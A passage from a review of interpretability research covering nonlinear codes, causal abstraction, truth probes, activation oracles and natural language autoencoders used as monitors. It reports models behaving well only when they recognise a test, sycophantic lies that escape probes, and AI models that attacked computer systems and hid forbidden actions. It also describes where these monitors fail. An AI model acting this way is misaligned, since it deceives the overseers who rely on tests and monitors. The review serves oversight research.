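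This reading fits the diluted shapes in Llama 3.1 8B well, and it may account for some of the dark matter. It explains the disagreement between seeds less convincingly, because the unstable features mostly track word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which don't look like positions on a smooth curve. Bhalla and colleagues chose their nine shapes because the concepts vary continuously, so the results don't show what share of a model's features belong to such shapes. Concepts that are simply present or absent may be represented by a direction alone.

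One could test the two readings by grouping the features of many SAEs by co-activation and checking whether unstable features and nonlinear errors are concentrated in the groups that form curves. If they are, the problem would lie in the target rather than the method. If they are just as common elsewhere, it would lie in the method. Replacing directions with shapes would require a more flexible decoder, which can find structure that the network never uses ("Codes that are not directions, and the cost of allowing any decoder").

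## Codes that are not directions, and the cost of allowing any decoder

Representations of months, weekdays and character counts form curves, but each curve lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, so linear methods can still isolate it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks with a code that linear methods could not isolate. Nonlinear decoders are an obvious alternative, but a flexible enough decoder can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

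### Position as magnitude

Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and whose only memory is a vector called the state. Each GRU read up to nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30, then a marker, and then had to repeat the sequence. Each token it produced became its next input.

To test the natural hypothesis that the state has a separate subspace for each position, the researchers trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied some positions' dimensions from the state for one sequence into the state for another. If the hypothesis is right, this should replace only the tokens at those positions. They also tested subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens and an intervention based on magnitude. The table gives the percentage of sequences that came out as predicted.

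| Numbers in the state | Accuracy without intervention | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Both linear interventions failed almost completely in the two smallest sizes. When GRUs with a hidden state of 64 numbers did not receive their own output as input, they learned a different code, and swapping pair subspaces worked 95 per cent of the time, so the search for subspaces was not simply too weak for networks this small.

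The small networks' gates, which set how far each new token overwrites each entry of the state, provided the clue to their code. In a network whose state has 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state more weakly than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network reads it by peeling off the strongest token first.

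Their own toy version multiplies the strength by 0.4 at each step. Suppose there are only two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the sequence has two positions:

h = first token + 0.4 × second token

| Sequence | State h | Larger entry | State after subtracting the first token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | (1.4, 0) | a | (0.4, 0) | a |
| a, b | (1, 0.4) | a | (0, 0.4) | b |
| b, a | (0.4, 1) | b | (0.4, 0) | a |
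| b, b | (0, 1.4) | b | (0, 0.4) | b |

Longer sequences work the same way, because the later tokens add up to less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, which can't outweigh the current one. The ninth token would have a strength of only 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how much the code can hold.

A linear readout can find the first token by checking which entry is larger, but it can't find the second. Each state's two entries add up to 1.4, so all four states lie on one line. The second token alternates a, b, a, b along that line, so no single threshold separates the a's from the b's. Copying a state's position along the line into another state copies both tokens at once, so there is no subspace to swap for the second token alone. It is still easy to change the second token from b to a by adding 0.4 × (a − b), which is (0.4, −0.4). This turns (1, 0.4) into (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4)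 into (0.4, 1).

The intervention that worked in the small networks adds the difference between the learned vectors for the new and old tokens, scaled by a learned factor for the position. When the researchers fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, instead of learning them, accuracy fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

Storage in the toy version is still additive, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. The feature "a in second place" always contributes (0.4, 0). But "a in first place" contributes (1, 0), which points in the same direction, so the two features differ only in magnitude and a dot product can't tell them apart.

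Real networks may not follow an onion code exactly, because the successful intervention learns a separate scale for each entry of the state, which allows a token's direction to change somewhat with its position. The intervention also worked in the largest networks, which keep positions in separate subspaces, so its success alone does not establish an onion code. The case for one also depends on the failure of the linear interventions. Probes provide further support. On states with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences, a small nonlinear network recovered 4 per cent, and a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97 per cent.

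### The search in language models

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect similar codes could arise there because many features also share the residual stream. An onion code needs only 30 directions for this task, compared with 270 if every token in every position had its own direction. But a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it has less need to store a sequence in one vector.

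No one has found an onion code in a large language model so far. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no nonlinearly encoded variable with an established causal role in a pretrained large language model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) directly checks whether five attention heads encode a token's position in the length of the vectors they write. The length was only weakly correlated with position (at most 0.31 in absolute value), and the vectors instead traced a smooth curve along two fixed axes.

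This evidence covers a few heads and one kind of information. Hewitt's steering vector, optimised to trigger different tasks at different strengths, shows that a language model can respond to magnitude in this way. Most searches have used linear methods, which would probably have missed an onion code.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Nonlinear decoders could find such codes, and they can also recover more features from a layer than dot products can ("Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions"). They need a test that doesn't assume features are directions, and the usual one comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a correct higher-level description of a more detailed system.

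Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that receives four numbers and reports whether "x₁ = x₂" and "x₃ = x₄" are both true or both false. The proposed algorithm computes the two equalities, then compares them. The network's first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two neurons are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so they could represent the left equality. An *interchange intervention* tests this. In the base input, (5, 5, 2, 7), the left equality is true and the right one is false, so the output is "different". In the source input, (1, 4, 3, 3), the left equality is false. Copying the values of the first two neurons from the source run into the base run changes the layer from (0, 0, 0, 5) to (0, 3, 0, 5). Both equalities are now false according to the algorithm, so the network's output should change to "same", and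 it does.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every such intervention gives matching results:

translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions that give the output the algorithm predicts. When a variable is not stored in particular neurons, researchers first apply a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to the layer's activations, then swap entries of the result and undo the map. If the map is a rotation, this is the linear method that Csordás and colleagues began with, but the definition allows any reversible map.

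*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also doesn't show where the network represents each variable. We can locate the variables only if each has a separate block of the network or of the alignment map's output.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test uninformative. With unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

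- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The researchers prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
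- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions requires the network to compute the algorithm's intermediate variables.

The proof constructs a map that does the required computation itself. Every input produces a different activation, so the map can recode activations so that each entry alone identifies the whole input. An interchange intervention then combines an entry from the source with entries from the base. If no input naturally produces that combination, the map can assign it any unused activation. Only countably many activations occur on real inputs, while uncountably many lead to each output, so there is always an unused activation on which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires.

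Such a map is a lookup table too large for anyone to write down. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether training could produce useful approximations. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, at all four sizes tested. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition.

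The researchers ran a sharper test on small networks whose algorithm they knew. They trained the networks on a logical task that two different algorithms can solve, and forced each network to use one of them. With linear maps, the correct algorithm reached perfect accuracy and the wrong one about 65 or 75 per cent. With nonlinear maps, both reached nearly perfect accuracy, so the results no longer showed which algorithm the network had learned. The test favoured linear maps, because training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons.

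In practice, trained maps do not succeed with every algorithm. In an equality task like the one above, one proposed algorithm copied the first input into an intermediate variable. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every map tested, which the researchers attribute to the maps being too small.

Linear maps may miss how a network stores something, but unrestricted maps succeed whether or not the network stores it. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

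### Too many explanations for a six-neuron network

A restricted decoder doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations instead of searching for one.

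They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations, and found an average of 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms instead of circuits, and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. This search found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

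One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. XOR can be built from either, so we have to choose the label by looking at the rest of the circuit, which often leaves both possible.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which do many tasks, are more constrained than a network that only computes XOR, though Méloux and colleagues did not test language models.

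The large totals also exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network with redundant copies may contain both. Ambiguity about which algorithm the network uses is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. It matters more when we want to know what the network will do on untested inputs, where two algorithms that agree so far may diverge.

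### Limiting the decoder's complexity

One response is to prefer the simplest map that works. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps on the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. The researchers were inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but could not justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may add something that is not in the model.

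Preferring simple maps assumes that the network's code is simple in the terms the researcher has chosen. A reasonable argument for this is that the next layer has to read the code with dot products and a simple nonlinear function, so a code that only a deep decoder can read would be of little use to it. But a network can read a code over several steps, as the GRUs did when they extracted and removed one token at a time.

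A nonlinear code can also be simple. For a state with 64 numbers, the onion intervention learns 30 token vectors and four sets of scaling parameters, or 34 × 64 = 2,176 numbers. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 free parameters. The two hypotheses are about equally complex by this measure, but only the onion intervention worked. Csordás and colleagues found it by looking at the gates, so they could test a specific nonlinear code without allowing every other one.

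### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The theorem's lookup table covers only the inputs used to build it, so it should fail when tested on new ones. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for deciding which maps to allow.

The results depend heavily on how new the test inputs are. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but their names also appeared in training, and the maps still reached 100 per cent accuracy on random models. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked on a random model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

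This is the most encouraging result in the debate, because the same nonlinear method now separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But it comes from only one task and one model size. The random model's activations also still contain the names, so a map trained on many more names might learn to compare them itself and generalise too.

The test also assumes that the network uses the same code for old and new inputs. If a model encoded common names one way and rare names another, a map that was correct for the common names would fail on the rare ones, and the researcher might wrongly discard it.

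### Polynomials as a middle course

Another option is to allow a particular kind of nonlinearity. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the directions of a sparse autoencoder with quadratic functions. In the simplest version, a dictionary entry measures the squared extent of an activation x along a direction w, which is (w · x)². More complex entries add or subtract several such squares:

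z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

A single quadratic entry can cover a whole ring, where an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs several directions. For the point (cos θ, sin θ), the entry x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at every angle. Its value therefore doesn't reveal the position on the ring, but its weights identify the plane the ring lies in. The sum of quadratic functions is also quadratic, so researchers can combine entries and work out their geometry from the weights alone. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the idea, gives this as a main reason for choosing polynomials.

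Dooms and colleagues compare three assumptions about the network. Under the *atomic* hypothesis, single squared directions are enough. Under the *composite* hypothesis, each entry can combine a few directions from a shared list, which suits concepts that occupy a small subspace. Under the *quadratic* hypothesis, any combination is possible. On Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, the quadratic version rebuilt activations best and the atomic version worst. This ranking is weak evidence about the model, because each looser hypothesis includes the stricter ones as special cases, and more freedom would normally lower the error on any data.

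In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most composite entries well. In one entry, the word "drug" lay between coffee, smoking and alcohol. In another, uses of "in" before a time were separate from uses before a place. This low dimensionality depends on the researchers' restriction to a few directions. Without it, most entries used a great many dimensions.

Other problems carry over from sparse autoencoders. Individual entries agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, although the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have also not yet ablated the entries to test whether the model uses them.

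Squaring also treats x and −x as meaning the same thing, which helps if a concept occupies both ends of a line. But the smallest toy network stored two unrelated features as h = 1 and h = −1. A quadratic entry can't distinguish them because both give h² = 1.

Quadratic functions can't decode the onion code either. Along the line of four states in the two-token example, the second token changes three times, from a to b to a to b. A quadratic function along a line is a parabola, which crosses any threshold at most twice. Decoding the second token takes a cubic, and decoding the third takes a polynomial of degree seven, although the GRU itself just subtracts one token and repeats the readout.

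## Truth as a direction, and tools that describe activations in words

A language model may write a false sentence because it has the facts wrong, because the user seems to want that answer, or because it is playing a role. The text often doesn't show which. If the activations showed it, a probe could serve as a lie detector, so researchers have worked a good deal on finding a direction in the activations that represents truth.

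### One direction, then two

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made the best-known early case for such a direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They collected short true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and plotted the models' activations along the top principal components, where the true and false statements formed separate groups. Probes trained on one set of statements could also distinguish true from false statements in other sets, and moving activations along the direction could make a model treat a false statement as true.

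Negation caused trouble. Probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth takes up two dimensions instead of one:

h ≈ average + τ g + τp s

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a second direction whose sign depends on negation.

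| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Germany | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether the sentence affirms it or denies it. In affirmative statements τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on those cannot separate g from s and learns their sum. Among negated statements, the true ones differ from the false ones along g − s. The dot product of the two directions is

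(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

The probe does no better than chance on negated statements if s is as long as g, and it gets them backwards if s is longer. Fitting affirmative and negated statements together, which separates g from s, and then reading truth along g fixes this.

This repair may be less necessary for more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative statements aligns more closely with the general direction as models become more capable. In the formula, this would mean that s gets shorter relative to g.

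### How far a truth probe carries

Negation is only one way test statements can differ from training statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes carried over among three sets of factual questions but failed widely between other tasks. It concluded that models represent truth in orthogonal subspaces for different domains.

The probes' failures on each other's data are better evidence for this than the right angles between them. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and perpendicular probes can detect the same thing. For example, if true statements lie near (1, 1) and false ones near (−1, −1), the readout vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. But each of those probes would also work on the other's data, and many of the real probes did not.

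The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUC of 0.96 on sets of factual statements, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred only weakly. When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statement was true, the first probe's average rose to 1.0 and the second's to 0.96. So the instruction brought the directions for different tasks closer together. It did not help with harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements remained mixed together.

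*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the most worrying gap for a lie detector. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth and to some existing honesty tests. But they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and one other kind of lying. Probes transferred to sycophantic lying much better in base models, which have had no training as chatbots. Chatbot training seems to have moved the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods.

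A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them, so at least one direction works for every kind of lie in the collection. But finding that direction required labelled examples of sycophantic lies. To be useful in practice, a probe would also need to catch kinds of lies missing from its training set, and the poor transfer to sycophancy suggests this one may not.

### Facts that change sides during a conversation

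A probe can also fail partway through one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer token to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Supplying both answers let them test the probe even on answers the model would not have given.

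Their summary score subtracts the probe's reading for the wrong answer from its reading for the correct one, then adds up these differences over all questions. If a conversation shifted every activation by the same vector, the shift would cancel in the subtraction. A negative score therefore means that wrong answers now tend to lie further along the "factual" direction than correct ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

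Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings for basic science questions also reversed. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, labelled by the real facts, and used the resulting, more robust probe from then on.

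They then replayed two ready-made conversations into the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it starts describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The readings for general questions stayed roughly correct, but those for questions about the topic of conversation reversed in both cases. The model's own answers changed in much the same pattern, as these percentages of correct answers show:

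| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the other, because people disagree about what a language model should say when asked about its experiences.

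Further experiments suggest that readings along the direction depend on the role the model is playing. When two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which one was speaking. Science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect, even one about a language model with the same name becoming conscious. A live conversation with Gemma gave similar results to a replayed one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore prefer to say that the representations adapt to a role rather than that the model has changed its beliefs.

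This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a probe once and keep using it. If the direction tracks what is true for the character, the probe will classify a false statement made in character as factual. Adding more conversations to the training set might help, as it did with opposite day, but only for situations that somebody has anticipated. An unsupervised method, which looks for a truth direction without labels, usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation. The same steering intervention also sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

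The study covers few conversations, and because the researchers read the activations after the answer had appeared, they could not easily test whether the model uses this direction. The effect was somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and nearly absent in one with 4 billion. This problem may therefore get worse as models improve, unlike the problem with negation, which seems to shrink.

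### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A probe tests for one property, which the researcher must choose before training it. *Activation oracles* are a more flexible alternative. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to accept activation vectors as part of the prompt and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher can, for instance, collect activations from a suspect model and ask the oracle what that model's goal is.

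The oracle's prompt has a placeholder token for each vector. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the vector under study, then after the oracle's second layer h becomes

h + |h| × v/|v|

For example, if h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), the formula adds (6, 8). This rescaling lets the oracle take vectors from different layers without adjustment. The method doesn't require concepts to be directions or curves, but the rescaling discards the length of v, so the oracle can't read anything that a model stores only in the length of an activation.

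Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answering yes/no questions about a text (such as whether it was positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received. The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples.

They then tested whether the oracles could find information that was not in the text. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. It also recovered a hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. On all four main tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three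 they also matched or beat methods that only prompt the model.

These are good results for a tool that needs no adjustment for each task, but where accuracy is 21 per cent, most answers are wrong. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Unlike an oracle, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has a built-in way to check its descriptions, by rebuilding the activation from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close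 to the original. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of feature strengths.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions still became more informative during training on three Claude models. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

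*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines what a good reconstruction score indicates about each claim in a description. A simple case suggests it may indicate very little. Suppose an activation is the sum of ten perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for each of ten facts. The verbalizer states all ten correctly and makes up an eleventh, and the reconstructor adds another such vector for it. The cosine between the rebuilt activation and the original is 10/√(10 × 11), or 0.95. The invented fact barely lowers the score, and the reconstructor could avoid even this small drop by learning to ignore claims of that kind.

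The score can also overlook useful information. The best single reconstruction from a description is the average of all the activations that fit it. Suppose one description narrows a value down to exactly 1 or −1, with equal chances, and another leaves a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average is 0 and the expected squared error is 1 for both, although the first description gives far more information. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the verbalizer on how well its description predicts the whole range of possible activations. On three model families, this kept the gains in useful information while slowing the growth of made-up claims.

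### Checking that the answer comes from the activations

A language model is a much more flexible decoder than the reversible networks that could match models with random weights to an algorithm. It has also learned a lot about what people and chatbots usually say, so it can produce a plausible description of an activation while using very little of the information in it.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct the text, work out the answer from it, and report that answer as if the original model had already computed it. Researchers call this *text inversion*. For example, an oracle that reports that a model was being sycophantic may have inferred this only from how the conversation reads.

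The most direct control is to keep the answer out of the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies and then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". Reconstructing this sentence would not reveal Maria Silva's favourite food. On the open models, oracles got about 14 per cent of such questions right, compared with about 5 per cent for models without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 they got 35 per cent. So the oracles read some information that is absent from the text, though not much here. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of them, so the facts may not have been easy to find in the activations.

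In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. This is encouraging, but the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, is a copy of Qwen with extra training, and it might have learned to draw conclusions from reconstructed text that the original Qwen does not. The text did contain the clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

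Another of their tests was about what causes a model's answers. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right answer, and then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge model then had to infer from the NLA's description whether it had. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the NLA's design raised them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt.

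With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to mention the method Qwen had used on a mathematics problem or to reveal the period of a book. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could earn the reward by repeating the text word for word. Training for reconstruction may therefore push an NLA towards text inversion.

Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalized those it could show to be false. This made such claims substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. A judge can only check claims about the text, and auditors mainly want NLAs for claims about what a model has left unsaid. When the text doesn't support a claim, the judge can't tell whether the claim is invented or correctly describes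 something the model left unsaid.

Vague answers had already been a problem for activation oracles, because nobody can prove them wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the problem to the training questions. To write new ones, they had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part. With these questions and several smaller changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

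Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would leave about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong from single answers. The filter only removes wrong guesses that vary, so it would miss an error if the oracle gave the same plausible answer every time.

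Errors can also make an oracle look worse than it is. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher score when the model had been sycophantic than when it had not, and ranking the cases by that score gave an AUC of 0.83.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that work toward that goal, including their own, had made disappointing progress, and that most existing methods struggle with large models acting over many steps. Models had also started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they are being tested. The team now picks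 a concrete task that stands in for a safety problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges each method by how well it does the task.

Their main example is an experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When the team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard in such work to show that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect of the intervention.

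The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The researchers measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but later decided that this had taught them little about whether the method was useful. They had also expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly not the case. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on the change, Nanda adds that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting new explanations, but work less well than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want. The team still considers reverse engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere.

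Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, with more emphasis on urgency. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved from a long-term effort to explain networks completely towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

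Researchers have also struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely. They have had more success turning activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. Monitoring is a harder use of these tools than investigation, because an investigator can treat a description as a lead and check it against other evidence, as the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 did, while a monitor has to pick out a few cases from many transcripts.

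Long transcripts make this harder, because running an NLA on every token takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This suits a signal that persists throughout the stretch. Descriptions were more likely to show that Qwen had made something up when the average covered more of the made-up passage, up to about its full length. But a signal at only one of 64 averaged tokens shrinks to a sixty-fourth of its strength, and secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply, became harder to recover as the stretch grew. Lindsey does not consider the monitors reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.
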